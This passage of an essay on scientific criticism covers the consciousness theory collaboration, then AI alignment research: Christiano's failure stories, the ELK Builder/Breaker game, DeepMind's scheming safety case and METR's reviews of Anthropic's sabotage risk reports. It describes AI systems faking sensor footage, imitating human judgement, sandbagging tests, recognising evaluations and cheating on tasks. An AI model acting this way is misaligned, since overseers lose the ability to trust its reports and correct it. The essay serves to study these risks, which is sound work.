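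Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory stressed the predictions that had come true and suggested that the electrodes had covered too little of the back of the brain to detect the synchrony. Defenders of the workspace theory answered that people had no reason to attend to an image's disappearance and may not have been very conscious of it. Both sides blamed a background assumption, as Le Verrier did with Uranus. Neither reply is obviously ad hoc, since researchers can test them by using denser electrodes or asking people to watch for the disappearance. But both sides had accepted those assumptions when they agreed to the test. The argument got angrier outside the project. After the first results came out in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly because they thought news reports had made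 it look like the winner.

The collaboration was very good at finding errors. It produced three clear discrepancies that opponents couldn't dismiss as a rival's bad experiment, and other theorists now have to explain them too. It did much less to change the participants' minds. By Deutsch's standard they weren't obliged to change them, because both theories were problematic and neither was a good explanation of everything the consortium had found.

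A smaller collaboration did end with one side admitting a mistake. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, using a different measure of happiness, found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee, and published the result in 2023. Happiness levelled off at around $100,000 among the least happy fifth of people, but kept rising with income for everyone else. Kahneman accepted that his original questions had been better at detecting unhappiness than happiness, and that he and Deaton had described their finding wrongly. This was easier for him than it would be for the consciousness researchers, because he was giving up one conclusion rather than a life's work.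 He could also replace that conclusion with a new one that explained both earlier results.

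## How are AI alignment proposals tested by objection on paper?

The scientists who disagreed about consciousness could show people pictures and record their brain activity. Researchers in AI *alignment*, the attempt to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, often can't test their ideas so directly. Many of them worry most about future systems that are better than people at nearly everything. A training method that works on today's systems might fail on those, and the first experiment to reveal this could be a disaster. The failure might also be hard to detect, since a system that successfully deceives its overseers seems honest to them. So researchers often criticise a proposal before anyone can properly try it.

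Developers build a modern AI system from a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. They use a procedure called gradient descent to change the numbers step by step until the outputs score well. They don't write the system's rules by hand, and usually nobody knows in any detail how the finished network gets its results. An objection to an alignment proposal is therefore typically a claim about what a network could learn while still scoring well in training.

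In 2021 the American computer scientist Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that year, described how he looked for such objections. He would propose a training method and then try to tell a plausible story in which it produced a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story was enough to rule the method out, even if he thought the events in it unlikely. He also ruled a method out if he could tell a story in which it was safe but so costly that developers would prefer an unsafe rival. If he couldn't find a story of either kind, he made the proposal more precise, which made it easier to find one.

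Christiano thought this would be quicker than experimenting, because inventing one story takes less time than finding out how a method behaves in practice. A method that survived would also have a good chance of working whatever future AI turned out to be like. He put the chance of finding such a method at 25 to 50%. If he failed, he hoped to combine the stories into an explanation of why the problem can't be solved, or of what further assumptions a solution would need.

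### Three proposals and three failure stories

His first example was training by human feedback. Suppose an AI system watches the world through cameras and controls some machines. Developers train one network to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People grade the predicted videos, and a second network learns to predict their grades. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted video would get the best grade.

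The problem arises if the predicting network learns to model the world better than the graders do. Some plans would then gain influence in ways no grader could follow, for example by changing a few configuration files so that an outside attacker can get in. The system could use that influence to feed false pictures to the cameras. A faked video can look better than any real future, so the search would pick the fake. Christiano didn't claim to know whether or when this would happen, only that it was consistent with everything he knew about the world.

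People still needed a way to judge plans they don't understand. *Iterated amplification* gives the graders AI assistants, which learn to answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones until a person can check each one. An assistant might point out that the new configuration files give strangers access.

Christiano's second story was about knowledge that nobody can split up in this way. Gradient descent might search through an enormous number of candidates and find a very good model of the physical world, which could even predict events off camera, such as which program a computer is running. But the search would be far more complex than any reasoning the assistants can do, and nobody could divide it into pieces for them. Developers would have to use the model or lose to competitors who did, yet they would have no way to ask it about events off camera, so a faked video could fool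 them again.

*Imitative generalisation* is meant to solve this. Developers look for a description of the world that people can understand and use to predict the videos themselves, rather than accepting any network that predicts the videos. If the description mentions the attacker, people can learn of the attack by reading it.

In the third story, the best description of the world is in terms of atoms. The recorded video sits in a computer made of atoms, so a person could read it directly from a simulation of those atoms. Adding facts about how atoms make up cameras and burglars would lengthen the description without improving the predictions, so the search would leave them out. People would have an excellent description of the world but wouldn't learn from it whether anyone had tampered with the camera.

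### Criticising the objection

Christiano then found that his objection failed as he had stated it, because no computer could simulate the world atom by atom. The computer is part of the world it simulates, so it would have to track all its own atoms as well as everything else. He repaired the objection by arguing that a network that can't track every atom must use higher-level concepts, and these needn't be the ones people use. They could be closer to physics than ours, or simply alien, and its description of the world could still leave out cameras and burglars.

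The repair is reasonable, because the objection didn't depend on the impossible detail. Lakatos's teacher did much the same when he kept his proof and replaced the step that had failed. But the repaired story is vaguer. It is fairly easy to see that a computer can't simulate itself atom by atom, and much harder to tell whether a network would settle on concepts that nobody can translate, though Christiano thought it probably could.

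The alignment researcher Rohin Shah wondered what would count as a legitimate story. He pointed out that one objection seems to work against every proposal: nobody can fully control what a network learns, or how it will behave in circumstances its developers didn't foresee. This objection has the fault Deutsch found in the myth of Demeter, that people could adapt it to anything. Christiano replied that for him it was only a starting point. He would then say what the network had learned, why that did well in training and what made it dangerous later, and he would drop the story if the details contradicted one another. He couldn't fill in every detail, so he stopped when the story seemed plausible enough. Shah answered that he couldn't reproduce that judgement. This is a weakness because Longino's conditions require critics and defenders to share some standards, and in 2021 the standard depended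 partly on Christiano's intuition.

### Builder and Breaker

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presented the method as a game in which a Builder proposes ways to train an AI system and a Breaker looks for cases in which they fail. In the paper's example, a system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what the vault's camera will show and chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. To predict the footage correctly, the system must represent the swap somewhere in its calculations, and in this sense it "knows" about the swap. The paper calls the problem of getting such information out *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

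A round has five steps. The first round went like this:

1. The Builder proposes a training method. Developers add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions, and train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened.
2. The Breaker describes a test case. The network and the people both reason with webs of linked variables, but the webs differ. The people's web includes "Where is the diamond?", while the network's has an entry for what is at each point in space.
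3. The Builder says what the reporter should learn in that case, which is to translate the network's variables into the people's. This is the *direct translator*.
4. The Breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and gives that as its answer.
5. The Builder can ask for more details or argue that the Breaker's case is implausible. If the argument works, the Breaker needs a new case. If it doesn't, the Builder needs a new method.

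The human simulator is hard to dismiss. In simple scenes people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people mislabel a few scenes, the simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. Otherwise, the reporters give different answers only when the footage would fool a person, which is when the answer matters. Christiano and colleagues said it wasn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, and that this was enough to make them look for a better method.

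They also limited the Breaker to counterexamples in which the network could understand the question, had the information to answer it, and still gave a plainly wrong answer. Borderline cases of tampering didn't count.

The Builder's next three proposals all try to give the reporter training data that the human simulator would get wrong.

| Builder's proposal | Why it beats the last bad reporter | Breaker's new counterexample |
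|---|---|---|
| One person plans some tampering, operates the vault and labels the footage | The planner knows about tricks that a viewer would miss | A reporter that reasons with human concepts better than any viewer does |
| AI assistants speed up science, so people understand more | People can plan and label tricks that used to be beyond them | Gradient descent may learn some things more cheaply than science can, so people can't afford to catch up |
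| Imitative generalisation finds the most predictive concepts people could adopt | People get the best concepts the same budget can buy | The best concepts may not include "diamond" or "robber", so people can't label the footage |

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The planner exploits number 9, and a viewer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the viewer gets this scene wrong, so training should favour the translator. But a reporter that checks for all hundred flaws gets it right, and fails only later, when the system uses an attack based on physics that people don't know. The report's example for the next row is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A program that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more resources to train.

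The Builder then tried methods to make training favor the translator even when both reporters score equally well, but the Breaker found counterexamples to those too. The report still predicted significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear idea of why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also offered prizes for outsiders' ideas. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* conceded that the failures ARC had in mind "may or may not come up in practice".

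### Two kinds of mistake

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that the game is best seen as cooperative, even though one player seems to be trying to beat the other. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. The Breaker mainly guards against accepting a plan that would fail, and the Builder against discarding one that would work.

A cooperative Breaker should look for the counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. Demski counts it as a good sign if the Breaker can find only a small technical fault, because this suggests that the plan is plausible enough to deserve a more detailed version. If the Breaker has only a vague feeling that the whole plan is doomed, small faults are still worth reporting, because they help the Builder if the feeling is wrong and rule out the bad versions one at a time if it is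 right.

Demski also thought that outsiders misread what Breakers say. When researchers discuss *wireheading*, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal, they claim only that rewards alone can't rule it out, but readers may think they are predicting that AI systems will do it. Feedback that fits what developers want to teach also fits an exact model of how the feedback is produced, so a system might learn to aim at the feedback itself. The human simulator is a counterexample of this kind.

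Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved part of this as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider a system that answers questions about the weather, using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers see the same reports, so they can check its answers about rain but not about sunshine, which the reports don't record. Asked about sunshine, the system could give its own best estimate or whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. They proved that if training depends only on a system's behaviour, no feedback can guarantee an honest system, even if every piece of feedback is correct.

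If Christiano couldn't find a solution, he hoped for an explanation of why a whole family of methods falls short, and this result comes close to one. It is easier to criticise than a story because anyone can check the definitions and the proof. But it applies only to methods that aim for certainty by looking at behaviour alone. It doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internal workings, and it doesn't estimate how likely a dishonest system is.

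### How close is this to Popper?

Popper's four-step schema fits Christiano's three rounds well. Nobody would have asked how to keep cameras and burglars in a description of the world before somebody proposed searching for descriptions that people can understand. Christiano's preference for precise proposals resembles Popper's preference for theories that rule out a lot. The objections were also open to criticism, and Christiano found a mistake in one.

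Most of the counterexamples are imaginary. A black swan refutes "all swans are white" because it exists, whereas a human simulator may never be trained. The unbuilt simulator still counts as a counterexample because Christiano and colleagues require a method to work in the *worst case*, whatever the network learns. The claim that a method meets this standard covers all possible networks, so one possible network is enough to refute it, much as one odd solid refuted Euler's formula for all polyhedra. Such a network doesn't refute the more modest claim that the method would work on the networks people actually train.

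Computer scientists are familiar with this gap between the worst case and practice. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every possible list, but programs have found the shortest route through thousands of real cities. A proposal for ELK might likewise fail in the worst case and work well enough in practice.

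Imagined counterexamples are also harder to check than mathematical ones. Lakatos's pupils could count the corners and edges of a solid, but a story about a future AI system always leaves out most of the details. Christiano admitted that nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a theorist who studies networks of points and lines can specify a hard case.

The human simulator fits all the training data as well as the direct translator does, a difficulty that Salmon would have recognised. The theory of poisonous chlorine fitted the Vienna records in much the same way. People could reject that theory as a bad explanation, but gradient descent doesn't involve judging explanations. It may tend to produce some kinds of network rather than others with the same score, but the developers would have to find out empirically which kinds.

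Christiano and colleagues defended the worst-case standard mainly on grounds of time and stakes. They feared that a method that relies on people being able to outwit an AI system could fail soon after systems became more capable, leaving no time to invent another. They thought simple, extreme cases were fair tests because there is no obvious reason for a method that works on a messy real network to fail on a simple one. Christiano never meant criticism on paper to replace experiments, and in 2021 he gave about even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experimental work would matter.

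Demski showed that the game doesn't have to be about the worst case. Suppose a Builder's argument assumes that at least one of several tossed coins will land heads, and the Breaker answers that they could all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if the result is a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the chance is small enough for the Builder to ignore. The Breaker's job is unchanged, but the Builder can now answer a counterexample by showing that it is too improbable to matter.

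### Do speculative dangers drive out good ideas?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied to Demski that the game misleads people in practice. Someone raises a speculative danger, the Builder designs around it, and someone raises another. After enough rounds, he wrote, researchers are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and have lost touch with the real problem.

Turner's example was a network that has learned from ordinary data, much of it produced by people, and that developers then reward for approaching a diamond. A Breaker will say that the network might learn to care about the reward process instead of the diamond. Turner conjectured that such a network doesn't start out with a detailed model of its own training. If the first rewards strengthen whatever in the network responds to diamonds, a motive concerned with the reward process might never develop.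 He admitted he could be wrong, but he thought researchers should respond to the Breaker by asking which training conditions would make the danger real, and then run experiments to find out. In his view, they too often concluded that simple reward training was hopeless and gave up the most promising solutions before anyone had looked at them properly.

Demski answered that Turner's argument about diamonds was a legitimate Builder's move. A counterexample isn't meant to close off a line of research for good, and researchers who get stuck elsewhere should come back to ideas that once looked unpromising. If an objection depends on something an experiment could settle, the Builder can run the experiment next. Turner accepted most of this, and said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, which might not be how Demski played it.

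Demski in turn admitted to a bias against experiments of this kind, because he didn't see how to use today's networks to predict, with much confidence, how far more capable ones would behave. He compared it to working out what lies over the next hill by looking only at this side. He suspected that a large enough network would contain the beginnings of both motives from the start, so training would have to distinguish between them.

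They still disagreed about what training favours. Turner expected gradient descent to favour networks that don't model their own training, because they are simpler. Demski said he would regard the worry about hidden deception as basically solved if anyone could find a measure of simplicity that reliably favoured such networks. He doubted anyone could, since the shortest program that fits a great deal of data about our world might well contain a model of that world, including the training process. Turner thought this argument proved too much, because it would count against any training signal, even a perfect one.

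Turner's complaint about the practice seems fair to me on both logical and psychological grounds. A merely possible failure is a poor reason to drop a simple method that somebody could test next month, and the students in the artificial worlds who gave up their hypotheses most readily ended further from the truth. But the complaint doesn't show that the Breaker's objections are false.

### From stories to estimates

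By 2025 ARC had moved on from telling stories about ELK. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), says that the problem made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into concrete experiments on current models. Other researchers have tried, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) treats the gap between what a network represents and what it reports as an empirical question. Its method trains a language model under many levels of oversight, from weak to strong, in the hope that the deployed model will answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. A Breaker would object that the model might instead learn to satisfy the strongest evaluator it met in training, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

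ARC now wants to predict a network's behaviour from the numbers inside it, instead of running it on some examples and assuming that the rest will be similar. The rule, according to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), is never to assume that behaviour nobody has seen resembles behaviour they have seen. A hundred good answers are no reason to expect a good average. Hume would have recognised the problem, but ARC has a practical reason for the rule, since a network that behaves well only when people are testing it would pass any number of such tests. (ARC does allow sampling from the outside world, for example to learn how often people ask for help with homework, because nobody has trained nature to fool us.)

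This work still follows the Builder and Breaker pattern. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that the finished code reveals nothing except what the program does. If a network's numbers hid its workings that well, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using such structure to make better predictions, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

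Outside criticism has also changed ARC's plan. David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025, sceptical of its agenda, and set out his objections that year in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, with ARC's support. ARC wanted to explain why networks behave as they do, but some facts have no deeper explanation, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Matolcsi asked how ARC would decide which regularities to accept without explanation. It might also accept "the model always behaves nicely", and could then miss deception.

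Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It had once been willing to treat even some facts about computation as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. Now it aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to take facts on trust only when they come from outside data. He called the new answers "less ambiguous, more falsifiable", and pointed out that if ARC fails, it can no longer blame an inexplicable regularity. In Popper's terms, ARC gave up an ad hoc way to escape refutation. The change doesn't answer the whole objection, because real AI systems learn from outside data, and Christiano acknowledged that ARC had done less work on that part.

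Christiano returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he estimated a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI systems become broadly superhuman, and gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before then. He called the agenda "a specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thought that if it was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for estimating how random networks behave, so outsiders can now try to beat its methods on a measured task as well as argue against them.

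In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He also said that ARC is prepared to abandon a method if the resources needed to explain a network grow faster than those needed to train one.

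## How are written arguments that an AI system is safe criticised?

ARC's researchers mostly worry about AI systems that don't exist yet, but a company with a finished system has to decide whether to release it. Other people may want to check the company's reasons. Some developers have begun to set out their reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Aircraft and car makers later adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

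A safety case starts from a top-level claim, for example that a bridge will survive any flood likely in the next fifty years. The author divides this into smaller claims about the piers, the deck and the river, explains why the smaller claims together establish the larger one, and attaches evidence to the smallest. This layout, like the numbered steps of Cauchy's proof, lets a critic point to the step that fails.

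The person who writes the safety argument usually works for the company that built the system and wants to sell it. Every claim needs supporting evidence, but the writer can supply all of it without asking what would show a claim to be false. Wason's students tested their guesses about numbers in much the same way, even though they had no commercial interest in the result.

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in his *Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the crash. The people working on it had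 already assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the listed hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but officials accepted the work.

### Listing the doubts and removing them

*Eliminative argumentation* is an attempt to reverse this habit. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it in the early 2010s at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh. The author lists whatever might be wrong with the argument, then removes the doubts one at a time, by finding evidence against them or by changing the design. Engineers call a recorded doubt of this kind a *defeater*. If it holds, it undermines a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The bridge engineer might list one of each:

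| What the doubt is about | The doubt | How she could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim that the piers will survive a spring flood | Unless drifting ice hits them | Add ice guards |
| The inference from "they would survive the worst flood on record" to that claim | Unless a worse flood comes than any in thirty years of records | Estimate rarer floods and design for those |
| The evidence, which is the readings of a river gauge | Unless the gauge stopped working at high water | Compare the readings with flood marks on old buildings |

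Her confidence in the claim is then the number of doubts she has removed out of the number she has listed. If she has removed her doubts about the ice and the gauge, she writes 2|3. This means that she looked for three ways to be wrong and has ruled out two, not that the claim has a two-thirds probability of being true. The method is close to Popper's in spirit, though Miller would ask what the confidence adds.

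The score gives every doubt the same weight. An engineer who has answered nine small worries about paint and railings but still doesn't know whether the piers will hold gets 9|10. The score also leaves out doubts that nobody has listed. A careless engineer who thinks of one problem and solves it gets 1|1, while a careful colleague who finds twenty and solves eighteen looks worse. The score is therefore a poor measure of safety, though it is still useful as a fair record of unfinished work. Anyone who counted the Nimrod's open hazards, for example, could see that work remained.

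*Assurance 2.0*, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published in 2021, addresses how much weight each doubt should carry. It requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. A minor doubt may stay on the list if somebody has assessed the risk and openly accepted it, but answering nine doubts doesn't make up for leaving a serious one unanswered. A critical rationalist engineer would treat an objection to her bridge in roughly the same way. The method doesn't reveal doubts that nobody has thought of, so the argument's author still needs other people to look for them.

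### Six outsiders read DeepMind's case

In May 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They argued that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way even if it was misaligned. With an *inability* argument like this, developers don't have to show that the model is aligned, which would be harder.

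Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe how six outsiders examined the safety case using Assurance 2.0. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They knew about safety engineering, AI governance or AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. Everyone first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's view. Many of the later objections were already on these lists. Two people then checked the logic of every step and criticised each other's findings. The team followed the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was *not* safe, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case.

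DeepMind's argument has two branches:

- **What harm requires.** To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and also basic *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
- **What the model lacks.** Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have enough stealth, or doesn't have enough situational awareness.

If both branches are true, the conclusion follows. The DeepMind researchers supported the branch about what the model lacks with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, which they had run and on which the model did poorly. They supported the branch about what harm requires with earlier papers and an analogy with employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so an AI system under similar oversight would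 have to be as good at hiding as those few people to cause harm.

This analogy depends on the premise that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", which DeepMind's diagram states without qualification. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph of assertion. They then looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure required exceptional stealth, because in each company a bad change went out through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

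### Are they really counterexamples?

The two cases are useful objections because they address one stated premise and anyone can look up the facts. Whether they refute it depends on what counts as severe. DeepMind's paper didn't define the term, so Barrett and colleagues defined it as over $1 billion in losses, over a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion, so it isn't a counterexample by their standard. CrowdStrike's outage does seem to qualify, since the news report they cite put the cost to the British economy alone at up to £2.3 billion.

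DeepMind could still reject it, because in another paper its researchers had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and a costly week of broken computers may fall short of that. This resembles the pupils' dispute over what counts as a polyhedron. The reviewers were right that DeepMind has to define "severe", because a claim that nothing severe can happen is very hard to criticise if the people making it can decide afterwards what counts as severe.

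A defender might also reply that both incidents were accidents, while the premise is about people who intend harm. That reply is weaker, because if an honest mistake can get through the checks, a saboteur can make the same change and pass it off as a mistake. An appendix to the review mentions, without details, a case to which the reply doesn't apply. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader, concealed enormous unauthorised bets. His deception was deliberate and the loss was far above the reviewers' threshold, so the dispute would be over whether he was one of the exceptionally stealthy few.

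Barrett and colleagues had other objections to the branch about what harm requires. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might find everything it needed to know in its instructions, and a model with awareness but no stealth might talk the staff into relaxing their oversight. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities. DeepMind's argument that the model lacks one or the other is logically valid, because if harm requires both, lacking either is enough. But showing that both are missing would be safer, because if stealth turned out to be unnecessary, the missing awareness might still support the conclusion.

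### What the tests could show

Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether a model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so Barrett and colleagues counted only about three different tests. A model could also fail these tests by giving up too soon or using its tools badly. Of the five stealth tests, only two gave much support to DeepMind's claim, and two others counted weakly against it.

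A model might also score poorly on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*, and a model with good situational awareness would be well placed to do so. The test results would then be the same whether the model lacked an ability or hid it, much as the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers in training. The DeepMind researchers acknowledged this possibility but gave no argument for ruling it out.

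Two of the reviewers also weighed the test results as a Bayesian would. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model does badly on tasks like these, and weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. They left probabilities out of their main findings because the figures would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found the exercise a good discipline, but its results weren't directly useful. Mayo would have predicted roughly this, since finding the weak points didn't require numbers.

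The review's appendix lists twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind's researchers had already noted. Under the simple score, each admission would have made their case look worse, but Barrett and colleagues gave DeepMind credit for these admissions. They called the case unusually explicit about its structure and possible faults, found the tests thoughtful and commended DeepMind for releasing them publicly. But they objected that DeepMind had left its doubts unresolved, without estimating the risks or explaining why anyone should accept them.

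### A review without a conversation

DeepMind's researchers clarified what the top-level claim meant before the review began, and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers had to work out much of the background themselves. They couldn't tell which tools the model would have, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release, which is severe if the safety case was published as research. They added that the gaps in the safety case reflected the state of the field rather than anything peculiar to DeepMind.

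Barrett and colleagues describe their review as a first response, so it isn't a debate. They wrote that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have sent the case back early to ask for the missing information. DeepMind's answers might have resolved some of the twenty doubts and shown others to be more serious.

Many of their recommendations are meant to make a case easier to criticise. Developers should say what decision the case supports, define the harm it rules out, describe the system, its tools and its permissions, and state what would make the case expire. Outside reviewers should form their own view of the weakest points before reading the developer's. When evidence must stay confidential, developers should say that it exists, explain its role and show it to trusted reviewers if they can.

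The recommendation about expiry matters because a safety case can go out of date before its critics respond. DeepMind's researchers expected their case to cover the model's immediate successors within four months. The review is dated 27 April 2026, almost a year after the case came out, so even a decisive objection would have come too late for the model it was about, though it could still improve the next case. In a follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried a new method on an imaginary robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its code. Their own case drew on DeepMind's. The critics corrected the error themselves by withdrawing the argument about oversight that their case had inherited.

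### METR and Anthropic

The research organisation METR, which tests what AI systems can do, has had much closer contact with the developer it reviews. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are less formal than safety cases but serve much the same purpose. METR's series of reviews began with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model sabotaging people's work in ways that lead to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

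METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes METR's exchange with Anthropic over the report. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent back its draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two objections it had rated significant and six it had rated minor. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had considered mainly whether training by reward could give a model dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training might do so too. The other was that Anthropic should say which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in claims that a test could prove false, which is the standard Popper set for scientific theories.

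Anthropic answered some criticisms privately, telling METR that an experiment on hidden sabotage had flaws and that the model was probably less skilled at it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR also noticed that the new report relied on an unlisted assumption, that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. Anthropic had listed this assumption in 2025.

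The most serious disagreement remained. METR thought the model might recognise many of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, in which case good behaviour on them would show little. METR had also caught the model cheating on its own tasks. It still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but said its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable up to a point, but nobody had that evidence when Anthropic released the model. Popper would also have said that we can't infer much from a record of past success.

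### The sixteen answers

An objection can uncover an error that nobody was looking for, as happened in these reviews. Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic went back to those five and reported that they had misunderstood the question or had become more pessimistic. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher. In its March review, METR objected that being asked again might have pressured the five to change their answers, and it assumed that all of them had.

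METR looked at the survey again in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). This time Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly given the new answer. Anthropic had decided that this person was "clearly answering something different". So the reported result was wrong, and METR had repeated the mistake in March. METR also saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think there had been much pressure.

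A worse fault was that the survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 49%. Even if all 16 had ticked it straight away, the result couldn't have shown that the risk was very low. METR also pointed out that an AI system could speed up research dangerously without fully replacing researchers. METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said that, on this evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion anyway because of its own tests, and because the model had been public for months with no credible report of it automating a field of research.

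METR's criticism changed Anthropic's text more clearly than its decisions. In its post on the March reviews, METR (2026) said it expected the public report to come to resemble the revised draft, and it expected a similar correction after the later review, which it published in May. The reviews don't report that Anthropic changed any decision about Opus 4.6, but METR agreed with the overall conclusion both times, so Anthropic had little reason to change one. A review that rejected the conclusion before a release would be a harder test of whether criticism changes decisions. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of both reviews, though it let METR publish them with one minor point reworded. METR wants Anthropic's control over future reviews limited to removing sensitive information.

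Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the model Claude Mythos Preview, opens with a public list of corrections made three days after the report's date. One clarifies that testers had tried to defeat a key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Readers who relied on the earlier wording can see exactly which claim to correct.

### Keeping a record of doubts

A defeater is only useful to later reviewers if they can find out what it was and how somebody answered it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers record defeaters haphazardly, and draws on 46 papers to identify 16 things that a good record should contain. In its example, a drone's safety case claims that the drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". A card for this defeater would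 record who raised it, what prompted it, which part of the system and which conditions it applies to, why it matters, how the engineers dealt with it and what risk is left.

Several of these items make the doubt itself open to criticism. Nobody can check a worry about "the wind" that doesn't specify a height or a type of drone. Gohar and colleagues also want engineers to keep rejected objections along with the replies. This seems wise, because a reply that was right for one version of a drone may be wrong for the next, and the people who remember the argument may have left. So far the researchers have shown only that the cards can be filled in for two example systems. They haven't tested whether people who use the cards find more errors, and filling in 16 items for every doubt could easily become routine paperwork.

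### Doubts written by AI

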